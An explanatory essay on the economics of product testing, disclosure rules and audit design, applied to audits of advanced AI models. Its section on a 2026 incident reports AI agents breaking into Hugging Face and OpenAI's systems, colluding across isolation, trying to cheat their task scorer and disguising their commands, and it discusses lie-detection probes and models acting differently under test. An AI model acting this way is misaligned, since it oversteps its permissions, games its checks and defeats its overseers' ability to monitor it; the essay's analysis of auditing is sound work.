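Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), in *Quality Testing and Disclosure*, found that requiring firms to publish whatever test results they have can backfire. In their model, a seller tests its product and discloses the results if disclosure is voluntary, but may choose not to test if disclosure is mandatory.

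Take a product that the firm has already made and that is worth either 100 or 0 to buyers, with equal chance. A test costs 5 and reveals which. (The cost is an addition for illustration. Polinsky and Shavell (2006), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, point out that testing is free in the original model.)

If disclosure is voluntary, buyers can't see whether a silent firm has tested. If they assumed it hadn't, they would pay 50. The firm could then test in secret, sell for 100 by disclosing a good result or for 50 by hiding a bad one, and earn 75 − 5 = 70 on average. Buyers can work this out, so they treat silence as a sign of a bad result and pay nothing. The firm therefore tests, because it earns 50 − 5 = 45 on average if it does and 0 if it doesn't.

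If firms that test must disclose their results, a law-abiding firm that discloses nothing can't have tested, so buyers pay 50 for its product. Testing still earns only 45, so the firm doesn't test and the rule fails to inform buyers.

| | Firm tests | Firm does not test |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary disclosure | 45 | 0 |
| Mandatory disclosure | 45 | 50 |

The firm is better off by 5 under a duty to publish all existing results. A company that campaigns for such a duty may have good motives, but it may also want to remain ignorant without arousing suspicion.

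Skipping the test loses nothing in this case, because the product already exists and the result would affect only its price. Matthews and Postlewaite find conditions under which buyers and sellers both prefer that nobody learns the quality. The missing test matters when its result could prevent waste or harm. Waste is the lesser problem, because the firm bears it. If making the product cost 30 and the firm could test first, testing would earn it 0.5 × (100 − 30) − 5 = 30, against 20 for selling untested, so it would test even under the disclosure duty. Harm to bystanders gives the firm no such reason to test, because it doesn't affect the price buyers pay.

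A disclosure duty may therefore need to be paired with a testing duty. A firm that published nothing would then be openly breaking the law, so a firm that wanted to avoid testing would have to invent a result. A firm that fakes a good result sells for 100, which is 55 more than it earns on average from honest testing, so the temptation to fake is far greater than the cost of the test suggests. Auditors who enforce both duties have to check whether the tests took place and whether the published results are true.

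Golding finds that compulsory testing can raise or lower welfare, even when firms report the results honestly. Testing gives firms a reason to make better products, because buyers will learn the quality of what they sell, but welfare rises only if that gain exceeds the cost of the tests.

### Voluntary against mandatory disclosure

In the published version of their paper, Polinsky and Shavell (2010) compare the two rules when some firms can test more cheaply than others. The same product can illustrate their reasoning. Suppose 50 of 100 firms can test for 5 and the other 50 can't afford to. Under voluntary disclosure, the first 50 all test. Half of them get good results and publish them. The other 25 stay silent and pass for untested firms, so the average product among the 75 silent firms is worth 33. Polinsky and Shavell write that firms like these 25 "ride on the coattails" of those that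 don't know their own risk.

More firms test when disclosure is voluntary, because testing is then more attractive than under a disclosure duty. A firm with a bad result can still sell for 33, whereas a duty would leave it with nothing. A firm without results gets only 33 instead of the 50 it would get under a duty.

A disclosure duty lets buyers see bad results as well as good ones, and it keeps them from wrongly suspecting firms that never tested. Polinsky and Shavell prove that either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society, but they couldn't find a simple condition that determines which. They expect too little testing under a duty because a firm usually captures only part of what the information is worth, and exactly half when the demand curve is a straight line. Letting firms hide bad results rewards them for testing, but only crudely.

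Liability can change the comparison. Under a negligence rule, a firm pays for harm only if it took too little care. In the model, firms take the required care, so buyers bear the harm and the earlier conclusions still hold. Under strict liability, a firm pays for all the harm its product does, however careful it was. Buyers know the firm will compensate them, so they don't need the test results and the choice of disclosure rule makes no difference. The results still influence what people buy, because a firm that discovers a danger raises its price to cover the expected claims. If buyers can reduce the danger by using the product carefully, and careless buyers can't claim, the firm even wants to publish bad news. This assumes the firm can pay, which is doubtful for very large harms.

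A disclosure duty also needs enforcement. Polinsky and Shavell assume that the state can find out, at least sometimes, whether a firm has test results, but that private auditors can't. They justify this difference by the state's power to issue subpoenas and compel testimony under oath. They add that if a government could perfectly regulate how much firms test, it should certainly make them disclose what they find. Real testing rules leave gaps. American bicycle makers must test their brakes with a rider of 150 pounds but needn't try a heavier one, so a maker that suspects trouble with heavier riders can choose not to test for it.

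Stricter enforcement doesn't always lead to more disclosure. In *Enforcement and disclosure*, Franke and Simons (2023) model a duty to disclose that applies only to firms worth less than a threshold, and an enforcer that is more likely to catch the least valuable ones. A firm caught hiding must correct its price and pay a penalty. If the penalty equals the overpricing, hiding is profitable whenever the chance of detection is below one half. Suppose the threshold is 30 on a scale of 100. If a worthless firm has a 75 per cent chance of being caught, firms below 10 comply and those between 10 and 30 hide. If a worthless firm is certain to be caught, firms up to 15 comply.

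As the worst firms leave the silent group, buyers become less suspicious of silence and pay more for silent firms. Some good firms then stop publishing their results. In the model, these firms outnumber those that newly comply, so fewer firms disclose in total, although prices are closer to true values on average. A regulator that judged its audits by the number of published results would conclude that they had failed.

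### Tests that a firm runs in private

A regulator, unlike a buyer, can order a product off the market, which gives a firm another reason to avoid finding out too much. In *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Herresthal (2022) studies a company and a regulator that both want safe products kept and dangerous ones withdrawn, but the regulator needs to be more certain that a product is safe. The company can run more tests at no cost. It tests either openly or in private, and if it tests in private, it can choose whether to show the regulator the results.

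In a simplified version with 100 products, 80 are safe, but nobody knows which. Further tests would prove 45 safe and 5 dangerous. The other 50 would remain unclear, with 35 of them safe and 15 dangerous. The regulator withdraws any product that is less than 75 per cent likely to be safe, while the company would keep selling any product that is more than 20 per cent likely to be safe.

Without further tests, each of the 100 products is 80 per cent likely to be safe, and all stay on sale. If the company tests and discloses the results, the regulator withdraws the 5 products found dangerous and the 50 unclear ones, each of which is only 70 per cent likely to be safe. The company would lose 35 safe products to remove 20 dangerous ones. It would accept losing a safe product only if that removed at least four dangerous ones, so it doesn't test.

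When the company can keep its results private, it does test. It reports the 5 dangerous products and withholds the other results. The regulator can infer that 80 of the remaining 95 products (84 per cent) are safe, and leaves all 95 on sale. Both sides prefer this to no testing, although the regulator would have liked to see the unclear results.

Secrecy harms the regulator when the two sides' standards are closer. A company that wanted to be at least 65 per cent sure of safety would give up 35 safe products to remove 20 dangerous ones, so it would test publicly. If it could test privately, it would hide the unclear results, and 15 dangerous products that the regulator would have withdrawn would stay on sale.

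Herresthal also considers a regulator that sees the company's findings with some probability, which is close to an audit rate. When full openness would stop the company from testing, the best probability lies between 0 and 1, and it falls as the two standards move apart. In the simplified version, it is 25 per cent for a company whose own standard is 50 per cent and 4 per cent for the one whose standard is 20 per cent. If the regulator looked any more often, the company would stop testing. This limit on auditing does not depend on the burden *k*, because being observed affects the company only through the decisions that follow.

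The result concerns tests that a company is free not to run. A mandatory testing rule, with audits above the floor, removes that freedom for the tests it lists, but a company can still drop any extra tests it would have run out of curiosity or caution. Herresthal applies the model to studies of drugs already on the market. She predicts that compulsory public registers of these studies improve decisions when companies and regulators roughly agree on safety, but make both worse off when they strongly disagree. Letting a company keep results secret doesn't help if it doesn't care about safety at all, because it then has no reason to test even in private.

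### Easy tests and hard tests

A firm that has to test its product can still choose a test that reveals little to buyers. DeMarzo, Kremer and Skrzypacz (2019), in *Test Design and Minimum Standards*, model a seller who secretly picks a test from a menu. Every test sometimes produces no result, so the seller can hide a failure by claiming there was no result. They show that the seller ends up choosing the test for which buyers pay the least when they see no result, and call this the minimum principle.

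Suppose buyers expected a test whose hidden failures were mostly mild. They would pay a fairly high price to a silent seller, one who discloses no result. The seller could secretly switch to a test that catches worse products, hide those failures, and still collect the high price. Switching offers no gain only when buyers already assume the test that gives a silent seller the lowest price.

This has one benefit, because sellers prefer reliable tests that separate bad products from the rest. But they gain nothing from finer distinctions among products that pass, so if simple tests are cheaper, the market moves towards pass-or-fail tests. The pass mark is also too low. In the earlier case where values run from 0 to 100 and one test in four gives no result, sellers choose a pass mark of 33, while a mark of about 58 would bring prices closest to true values, measured by the average squared difference.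 DeMarzo and colleagues conclude that a regulator can improve matters by setting a minimum standard. A disclosure rule that lets firms choose the test may mostly produce certificates that nearly everyone can get.

Firms choose tests differently if they already have a good idea of the result. In an extension of the model, sellers with favorable private information choose harder tests to set themselves apart from sellers with unfavorable information, who choose easier ones. Gill and Sgroi (2011), in *The Optimal Choice of Pre-Launch Reviewer*, likewise find that passing a tough public test strongly improves buyers' opinion of a new product.

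Passing an easy test may be worth so little that a good firm doesn't disclose it. Harbaugh and To (2017), in *False Modesty*, show that when the receiver has some information of its own, the weakest senders with good news have the most reason to disclose it, so disclosure can make a sender look bad. If the standard is low enough, every sender may withhold good news. When a firm declines a voluntary safety label, a regulator should therefore check how hard the label is to get before drawing conclusions about the firm.

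### How publicity moves the audit ceiling

In the running example, the firm accepts any audit rate up to (*R* − *c*)/*k*, which is 0.4. Publicity can change all three terms. If the regulator publishes its audit reports, the firm has to prepare for press coverage and for competitors who read about its methods. If preparing for these raises *k* from 10 to 15, the ceiling falls to 4/15, or about 0.27. If strict confidentiality lowers *k* to 5, the ceiling rises to 0.8. The floor stays at 0.1 in both cases, provided that honest and dishonest firms bear the same burden.

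A firm's ceiling also depends on what the tests are likely to show. If *k* is again 10 and a published pass in an official test is worth 2 in extra sales to a firm confident of passing, the pass cancels out the cost of testing and the firm's ceiling rises to 6/10, or 0.6. For a firm that expects bad news, publication might cost 2 on average, for example because there is a one-in-ten chance of a result that would lose it 20. Its ceiling then falls to (6 − 2 − 2)/10 = 0.2.

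| Disclosure rule and firm | Audit floor | Audit ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Published audit reports, *k* = 15 | 0.1 | 0.27 |
| Strict confidentiality, *k* = 5 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| Published results, firm expects to gain 2 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Published results, firm expects to lose 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

The floors in the last two rows change because publishing results also changes what a firm gains by skipping the tests. The confident firm can't get its pass without taking the official test, so it would test even if nobody audited it. The worried firm saves 4 by reporting a false result, 2 from skipping the tests and 2 from avoiding bad publicity, so deterring it takes an audit rate of 4/20. That is the only rate the worried firm would both accept and obey, and if it expected to lose any more from publication, no rate would meet both conditions. When results are published,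 the firms most willing to accept audits are therefore the ones that need the least auditing.

Firms with good private results therefore want publication and can accept frequent audits, while firms with bad results want confidentiality, few audits or preferably both. Letting each firm choose whether to publish would do little for firms with bad results. If the public could see which firms had chosen confidentiality, it would assume the worst about them, much as buyers do about silent firms. Confidentiality protects a firm with bad results only when the rule imposes it on everyone, so such a firm has good reason to argue for it as a principle for the whole industry.

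A firm's support for light auditing can therefore be a warning sign, but a weak one, because a firm with excellent products and an audit burden of 30 would have the same ceiling of 0.2 as the worried firm. Suppose 20 of 100 firms have something to hide and all of them ask for light audits, while 30 per cent of the other 80 ask for the same thing because audits disrupt their work. If a firm asks for light audits, the chance that it has something to hide then rises from 20 to 45 per cent. That is a reason to ask what the firm finds burdensome, though the firm is still more likely than not to be honest.

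The regulator can learn more about why a firm objects to audits by offering to remove the burden. It might do the audit outside the busy weeks before a launch, or read sensitive documents at the firm's offices. A firm that fears disruption will then accept more audits, whereas one that fears the findings will look for another objection.

### Firms that report their own violations

So far, a firm that broke the testing rule had no reason to admit it. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) shows how a regulator can get violators to come forward without weakening deterrence. Violators who report themselves pay a fine equal to the average fine they would face if they kept quiet, and the regulator doesn't examine them. Someone facing a 10 per cent chance of a fine of 20 would pay 2. Because the expected fine is the same either way, violators have no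 reason to refuse, and breaking the rule becomes no more attractive. The regulator saves the cost of examining them, and people who dislike risk benefit from swapping an uncertain fine for a certain one.

The discount for self-reporting must be smaller when audits burden the firm. At an audit rate of 0.1, honest testing costs the firm in the example 3, which is 2 for the tests plus an expected audit burden of 1. If the firm could skip the tests, report this and pay only 2 with no audit, it would always do so. The fine for self-reporting therefore has to include the audit burden the firm escapes, which raises it to 3. Skipping the tests and keeping quiet also costs 0.1 × (20 + 10) = 3 on average, so the firm still has no reason to hide the violation.

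The saving in audits is modest at these rates. If 20 of 100 firms have tests that cost 5, those firms would rather break the rule than test. Once they report themselves, the regulator has to audit 10 per cent of only 80 firms, which saves two audits. Knowing which 20 products are untested is worth much more, but if the regulator makes the firms run the missing tests, reporting costs them at least 5 and they stop reporting. At an audit rate of 25 per cent, staying silent would cost them 7.5, so the regulator could demand the tests plus a fine of up to 2.5.

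Firms report their own violations only under the threat of audits, as with the EPA's audit policy. Kaplow and Shavell find that self-reporting can raise or lower the best examination rate. Examinations cost less overall because people who report are exempt, but each person whom the law deters has nothing to report and so joins the group that the regulator still has to examine.

Publicity makes it more expensive for a firm to confess a violation. If news of the violation costs the firm 2 in lost sales and the audit rate is 0.1, staying silent costs it 0.1 × (20 + 10 + 2) = 3.2 on average, because the news comes out only if an audit finds the violation. Confessing costs it the full 2 plus the fine, so the firm will confess only if the fine is no more than 1.2. A regulator that wants firms to report themselves must therefore either keep the reports confidential or set much lower fines for confessed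 violations.

### Confidentiality instead of an audit cap

Confidentiality gives a regulator something to offer a firm besides fewer audits. By lowering *k*, it makes the firm more willing to accept, without the risk that a low cap will push the audit rate below the floor. The firm in the example has a ceiling of 0.4, so it would refuse to have half of its releases audited, but it would accept that rate with confidentiality. Confidentiality doesn't always make a deal possible. For the developer whose tests cost 5, it raises the ceiling only from 0.1 to 0.2, which is still below the floor of 0.25.

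A firm that asks for confidentiality should settle the audit rate at the same time, or the regulator may use the lighter burden to obtain more audits. The regulator has to consider how confidentiality affects the penalty. If half of the penalty of 20 comes from losing customers when a violation becomes public, keeping violations secret cuts *F* to 10 and doubles the floor to 0.2. The promise of confidentiality should therefore cover what auditors read at the firm and leave the regulator free to announce violations and clean audits.

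Keeping test results secret can also weaken detection by outsiders, because competitors lose a specific claim to check. Plambeck and Taylor (2015), in *Testing by Competitors in Enforcement of Product Standards*, note that firms have a reason to test their competitors' products, since a proven violation can get a rival's product blocked from sale. They find that testing by the regulator crowds out this effort and can make firms try less hard to comply. A regulator can rely on competitors and test only to verify their evidence in industries with a moderate number of competitors that have strong brands and high quality.

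Buyers and the public lose the most from confidentiality. They can't choose safer products or take precautions against dangers that only the regulator knows about, and they can't judge whether the regulator is doing its job. In the example, if the regulator can always obtain the firm's ceiling, confidentiality lets it audit at 0.8 and gain 8 per release, while publication lets it audit at 0.27 and gain about 2.7. Publication is the better choice only if the information is worth more than 5.3 per release to everyone else. It could easily be worth that much for a product that millions of people use, but it could be worth much less for a component sold to a few expert customers who run their own tests.

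The loss also depends on who pays for harm. Polinsky and Shavell's model implies that buyers need the results less when the firm is strictly liable and can afford the damages. Victims have the strongest claim to know the results if they would go uncompensated. Secrecy also helps a captured regulator, because outsiders can't compare the auditors' findings with the regulator's response.

A promise of confidentiality is easier to enforce than a cap on the probability of audits, because a leaked report is easy to detect and a court can punish the leaker if the source can be traced. But a published trade secret can't be made confidential again, whereas a regulator that audits too often can return to the agreed rate the following year. A later statute can also override the promise, and recent AI laws include disclosure duties. A cautious firm will therefore care more about which documents the auditors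 may copy and take away than about what the regulator promises to keep secret.

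## How deep audits of advanced AI models must go

Real audits miss some skipped or falsified tests, and they miss more when the firm restricts what the auditors may see. The example has so far assumed that audits miss none. Suppose instead that an audit finds skipped or falsified tests with probability *d*. A firm that skips its tests then expects a penalty of *adF* instead of *aF*, so the audit floor rises from *c*/*F* to *c*/(*dF*).

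In the example, the lowest audit rate that deters the firm becomes 0.1/*d*, where *d* is the probability that an audit catches a violation. If audits catch half of violations, the regulator has to audit one release in five instead of one in ten. If they catch a quarter, the minimum rises to 0.4, which is also the highest rate the firm will accept. If they catch less than a quarter, no rate the firm will accept is high enough to deter it.

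But a shallower audit also burdens the firm less. If keeping auditors out of the most sensitive systems halves *k* to 5, the ceiling doubles to 0.8. The effect of a limit on depth therefore depends on how fast *d* and *k* fall together. A deal exists if *c*/(*dF*) is no higher than (*R* − *c*)/*k*, which rearranges to

*k*/*d* ≤ *F*(*R* − *c*)/*c*.

The right-hand side is 40 in the example.

| Audit | *d* | *k* | Floor | Ceiling | Firm's cost at the floor |
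|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full depth | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | 0.4 | 3.0 |
| Half the burden, little detection lost | 0.9 | 5 | 0.11 | 0.8 | 2.6 |
| Half the burden, half the detection | 0.5 | 5 | 0.20 | 0.8 | 3.0 |
| Half the burden, most detection lost | 0.2 | 5 | 0.50 | 0.8 | 4.5 |
| Half the burden, nearly all detection lost | 0.1 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.8 | No deal |

If a limit on audits halves both burden and detection, the firm gains nothing at the floor, because each audit is half as burdensome but audits are twice as frequent. The firm gains only from limits that reduce burden by a larger proportion than detection. It knows best which parts of an audit are burdensome, but the regulator has to work out how much each of those parts would reveal.

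More frequent audits can't always make up for shallow ones. If *d* is below 0.1, the firm does better by skipping the tests even when the regulator audits every release. A single value of *d* also hides differences between violations. For example, auditors who never see the original logs will miss every forged log, however many releases they audit.

False alarms lower the ceiling and also raise the floor. If auditors wrongly penalise honest firms with probability *f*, the floor becomes *c*/((*d* − *f*)*F*), because honest firms risk the penalty too. With *d* at 0.5 and *f* at 0.05, the floor rises from 0.20 to 0.22. If auditors penalise honest and dishonest firms equally often, no audit rate deters anyone.

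### What access, data and compute buy

For an AI model, *d* depends partly on how much of the model the auditor can see. AI companies resist giving access because it could expose trade secrets and private information. Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured how far data and compute can replace access. They varied all three, measuring data by the number of queries the auditor can make and representing compute by the size of the auditor's own model.

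A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. At the lowest level of access in the study, the auditor sees only the final answer. The next level adds the score or the word probabilities behind that answer, and further levels add the hidden layers one at a time, starting nearest the output. For each combination of resources, Goyal and colleagues trained a small neural network, the probe, to do the audit, and scored it on cases it had not seen. They ran each combination 64 times and plotted which combinations performed equally well. An auditor can trade data for access where having plenty of data and little access works as well as the reverse.

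They did this for three audit tasks. In the fairness task, the probe estimated how far a model's average predictions differ between two groups of people, using 1,650 small classifiers and synthetic data. The manipulation task used 1,500 similar classifiers and a simulated developer that sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input. In the lie-detection task, the probe classified replies from four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters as lies or not. The lies in the training data came from cases where the model was instructed to deceive.

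The fairness figures in the table are reductions in the estimate's average error. The other figures are gains in the probability that the probe ranks a random dishonest answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A probability of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

| Task | More access | More data | Larger probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness | 0.01 to 0.03 | 0.04 to 0.10, with larger probes | 0.02 to 0.10 |
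| Manipulation | 0.08 from the score, 0.06 from the last hidden layer, 0.05 from the first | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Little, beyond the smallest probes |
| Lie detection | 0.13 from the last hidden layer, at most 0.01 from each other layer | 0.17 without hidden layers, 0.06 with them | At most 0.035 with 3,000 transcripts |

Fairness audits need little access to the model because they estimate the difference between two averages of its outputs, and the accuracy of that estimate depends on how many outputs the auditor has. If a developer refuses deeper access for such an audit, the regulator can accept more queries instead and lose almost nothing.

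The manipulation task most closely resembles a firm falsifying its test results. When the probe had only the model's yes-or-no answers, it scored about 0.5 regardless of its size or the number of queries. The simulated developer had picked plausible substitute answers, and the final answer alone doesn't show which input produced it. An agreement that gives the regulator unlimited queries but no access to the model's internal workings would therefore not deter this violation.

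Lie detection falls between these cases. The probe scored 0.92 with 100 transcripts and one hidden layer, 0.90 with 3,000 transcripts and no hidden layers, and 0.98 with 3,000 transcripts and one hidden layer. The extra data did not quite make up for the missing layer, except on the Mistral model. With only the text of the replies, scores ranged from 0.78 on Mistral to 0.91 on Gemma, so a regulator that set its access requirement by testing one model could choose a requirement that is badly wrong for another.

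These scores are for the kind of lie the probe was trained on. On other kinds, the average score with full access and the most data fell from 0.99 to 0.67. For one kind, where a model under pressure picks an answer it would not otherwise give, the probes for Llama and Mistral did no better than guessing. More data often worsened performance on unfamiliar lies, and more access sometimes did too, perhaps because the probe fit its training examples too closely. An auditor relying on such a probe will catch familiar deceptions much more often than new ones.

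Goyal and colleagues don't claim that their trade-offs hold for other audits. The classifiers in the first two tasks take only five inputs, and the transcripts come from a benchmark rather than real use. Better methods might achieve more with the same resources. But their plots show the best of the 64 runs on the test data, which overstates how reliable an auditor could expect the probes to be. The size of a probe is also a poor guide to how much computing power an auditor needs for other work, for example to rerun a developer's tests of a model's hacking ability.

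### A negotiated investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent here is a copy of a model that uses software tools to work through a long task. OpenAI invited outsiders to examine the agents' behaviour, and METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, published the results in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR staff and a contractor from Redwood Research, another research group, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They were investigating an incident rather than checking tests required by law, but the terms they worked under show what a developer may want to negotiate.

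| Subject | What the investigators got | What they did not get |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Seven, including which models took part, how the agents collaborated and reasoned, and whether they hid their actions | How the behaviour arose in training, how well safeguards worked, how far the security breach went, and OpenAI's own investigation and remedies |
| Period | 26 June to 13 July | Earlier incidents in training and the agents' later break-in to OpenAI's own systems |
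| Models | GPT-5.6 Sol, which made up about 5 per cent of the agents involved | The internal research model behind the other 95 per cent |
| Records | About 1,300 transcripts with the agents' reasoning, and 1.2 million entries from the message board they used | Direct access to data on OpenAI's systems |
| Publication | Freedom to describe the scope and terms in outline | Control over other non-public information, which OpenAI could redact |

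Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) gives a shorter period, starting on 7 July. METR explains that OpenAI's limits began on 26 June but nearly all the transcripts date from 7 July or later. OpenAI said it had deactivated and encrypted the internal model after the incident, so its own researchers couldn't query it either.

Within these limits, the investigators found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to learn how the automated scorer of their tasks worked so that they could cheat it. METR could also test whether OpenAI had supplied nearly all the relevant transcripts. The investigators drew 100 random messages from the message board, looked for the agents that had written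 them among the transcripts, and concluded that the agents in their data were responsible for well over 95 per cent of the board's activity in the period. Comparing two sets of records takes little effort and is a useful check on a firm's honesty, provided that the firm can't alter both.

OpenAI first planned for two days and supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of intrusion. After METR pointed out gaps, OpenAI invited the team back twice and added a broader set of transcripts. Until the last visit, the investigators thought that a name appearing all over the message board referred to a phase of some project, when it actually belonged to an agent that had organised much of the work. If the audit had ended after the original two days, they would have published that mistake.

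Compute was also a constraint. OpenAI raised the limit on how much text the team could process from 40 million to 400 million tokens (fragments of words) a minute, and METR estimates that it used about $400,000 in free credits. Most transcripts were far too long for people to read, so the team had GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models under investigation, analyse them. The model made errors that the team took some time to notice, and it tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about. METR found no case of it lying in its analysis but could not rule this out.

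METR reports that OpenAI made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text, one of which removed details of how the internal model was trained and used. OpenAI also limited the report to thirty verbatim extracts of the agents' reasoning. In a footnote, the investigators write that they knew they risked discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected their judgement calls in drafting and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. An auditor that depends on invitations has to stay below the audit ceiling of the firm it is auditing, and here this may have softened the report as well as limiting the visits.

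Goyal and colleagues call this the sole external investigation and treat its limits as a sign that auditors' authority remains unsettled, but OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* says that other external advisers, including the security firm CrowdStrike, validated key findings. METR praises OpenAI's openness and calls the exercise an excellent precedent. It can still be a poor template for other audits, because the investigators could answer the agreed questions in depth but had no chance of detecting anything outside them. A firm that knows an audit's scope in advance can make sure that whatever it wants to hide falls outside it.

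The agents had also tried to falsify the evidence. Over 7 per cent of the transcripts contained entries in which an agent had disguised the command it was running. The cases the team found were all small trials and easy to spot, but the team couldn't rule out subtler ones. AI models may also behave differently when they are being tested. If they do, a developer could run every required test and report every result truthfully, but the results would still mislead the regulator, and an audit that only checks the developer's honesty wouldn't detect this problem.

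### Firms that make themselves hard to inspect

A firm can lower *d* on purpose. Heyes (1994), *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, models such firms and is the origin of the advice to inspect less often and more thoroughly. In the model, more frequent inspections or higher fines can increase concealment so much that a factory takes less care to prevent violations, whereas more thorough inspections always lead to more care.

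Concealment can also save the firm money in the running example. Suppose the firm can spend 1 on concealment that lowers *d* from 1 to 0.25. At an audit rate of 0.1, skipping the tests and concealing it costs the firm 1 + 0.1 × 0.25 × 20 = 1.5, apart from the burden of the audit, while testing costs 2. The regulator has to double the rate to 0.2 to deter the firm from doing this. If deeper audits caught half the concealed violations, a rate of 0.1 would be enough.

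The factories in the paper can conceal things by buying the land around the plant, so that inspectors with remote sensors have to stand further away, or by giving inspectors too much data to go through. One chemical company funded a long court case against aerial photography by the EPA. An AI developer could similarly keep few logs, or produce far more documentation than auditors can read. The transcripts at OpenAI were hard to read even though nobody had tried to make them so.

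Firms also need time to get better at concealment, because much of it depends on how the plant is designed. Heyes therefore predicts that more frequent inspections will appear most successful at first and then less so, while the benefits of more thorough inspections will grow. The model predicts this decline even if the inspectors don't change, though it can look like regulatory capture. The paper supports its assumptions with anecdotes rather than data, and it leaves out false accusations.

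### A game about deleting data

Privacy laws in Europe and China let people demand that companies delete their personal data. Removing a person's influence from a trained AI model, known as machine unlearning, is harder than erasing a database entry, and it usually makes the model less accurate. In *Governing AI Forgetting*, Lin, Ding and colleagues (2026) model an operator that decides how thoroughly to unlearn and an auditor that decides how many tests to run.

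The operator chooses a number ε, which is zero if it removes the data completely and grows as it removes less. Its loss of accuracy is proportional to 1/ε and to the square of the share of data that people want deleted. If the auditor runs *t* tests, the chance that at least one exposes the operator is

1 − *e*^(−*t*ε).

An operator that fails a single test pays a fine and must unlearn to a required standard. The auditor values both thorough unlearning and the revenue from fines net of testing costs.

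With a fine of 20 and a cost of 1 per test, the auditor's best response to an ε of 0.1 is about seven tests, which catch the operator half of the time. If ε is 1, three tests catch it 95 per cent of the time, because sloppier unlearning is easier to detect. As deletion requests increase, unlearning reduces accuracy more, so the operator unlearns less thoroughly. If the fine and the number of requests are high enough, the auditor then does best to run fewer tests, which Lin and colleagues call a paradox. If the fine is low, it should keep adding tests as requests increase.

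They also compare an auditor that announces its number of tests in advance with one that keeps it secret. Announcing always gives the auditor a higher total payoff, as commitment does in the inspection game. Commitment leaves the audit rate unchanged in von Stengel's game, but here the rate can change. An auditor that cares enough about revenue commits to fewer tests than it would run in secret, and the operator then unlearns less thoroughly. Announcing can therefore benefit the auditor while leaving the people who asked for deletion worse off.

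The results depend on the generous assumptions that the auditor knows how much accuracy the operator loses, has the best possible test and can repeat it with independent errors. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that repeated tests on the same model may make the same errors. If one test catches a violation 25 per cent of the time, four independent tests catch it 68 per cent of the time, but four that always make the same errors catch it only 25 per cent of the time. The formula also penalises partial success, because an operator that has already met the standard of a corrective order can still fail a test and pay the fine.

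Lin and colleagues set the model's parameters using a simple classifier of handwritten digits with 7,850 parameters and 1,000 training examples. In the simulations, announced audits raised the auditor's payoff by up to 2,549 per cent over a simpler method that ignores the operator's strategy. That figure depends on the relative weights given to revenue and privacy, so it isn't a forecast of what a regulator would save. They call their account one plausible explanation for why China has reduced some data audits while several European countries have increased theirs.

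### Reports that slip past repeated audits

An auditor's tests are limited by the evidence available, and the firm often decides how much to supply. *A benchmark for strategic auditee gaming under continuous compliance monitoring* (Burnat and Davidson, 2026) simulates a firm that reports a figure about its system twelve times, as a large online platform in the European Union might do every six months. It tests five ways of gaming the reports against five audit policies. When the auditor checks a report, it compares the reported figure with the true one and flags any gap too large to be due to chance.

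The smaller the sample behind a report, the larger the gap an auditor must attribute to chance. If the true figure is about a half and the report covers 1,000 cases, the auditor flags gaps above 0.031. With 100 cases, it tolerates gaps up to 0.098. A firm that overstates its figure by 0.05 is therefore caught if it reports on 1,000 cases but not if it reports on 100, even if the auditor checks every report. One policy in the benchmark also flags any report with fewer than 500 cases. This catches a firm using a small sample to hide an overstatement at the first audit, but it would also flag an honest firm that had few cases.

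A firm can also exploit knowing when audits will happen. A firm that knew which reports the auditor would check told the truth in those and overstated the rest, and none of the five audit policies ever caught it. Under one policy, the auditor starts checking every report after finding a suspicious gap, but this firm's checked reports never contained one. When Burnat and Davidson kept a random audit schedule private, the auditor caught both a firm that always overstated and one that tried to guess the schedule, in all 30 simulated runs. As with air pollution monitoring, firms can safely know how often audits happen, but not the dates.

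The benchmark stress-tests particular tricks. It contains no payoffs, so it can't show that a firm would gain by using any of them, and Burnat and Davidson don't estimate how common they are among real companies. The arithmetic of sample sizes still holds, and it matters for negotiated limits. An agreement that lets a developer supply fewer test records can defeat an audit as completely as one that reduces the number of audits, and it will look much more harmless.

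### Levels of assurance and what they cost firms

A regulator can't write a detection probability into an agreement, because nobody can measure it directly. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a substitute, four AI Assurance Levels that describe how much confidence an audit justifies. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and can draw conclusions mainly about one system. At higher levels, they verify more for themselves and also examine the company's decisions, security and internal use of AI. At level 4, they could rule out significant deception by the company.

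For advanced AI in general, Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1, which they describe as the peak of current practice. Level 2, their near-term goal for the leading developers, requires more non-public information and less reliance on the company's statements. They consider levels 3 and 4 not yet feasible. So a regulator that writes a testing rule today has to assume that some deception will get past its auditors, and set the audit rate or the penalty higher to compensate.

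Many light audits can fail to deter cheating because a firm can choose a method they miss. Suppose a light audit burdens the firm by 2 and catches 30 per cent of crude violations but no careful forgeries, while a deep audit burdens it by 12 and catches 90 per cent of both. A light audit of every release brings an honest firm's total burden to 4, and a dishonest firm still gains from forgery. A deep audit of one release in nine deters both kinds of cheating and brings the honest firm's total burden to 3.3.

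Even a deep audit goes out of date, because developers constantly change their models and the software around them. Brundage and colleagues warn that a conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. They also suggest combining occasional deep reviews with automated monitoring and extra reviews after major releases or incidents. An agreed number of audits is therefore a poor guide to a firm's total burden.

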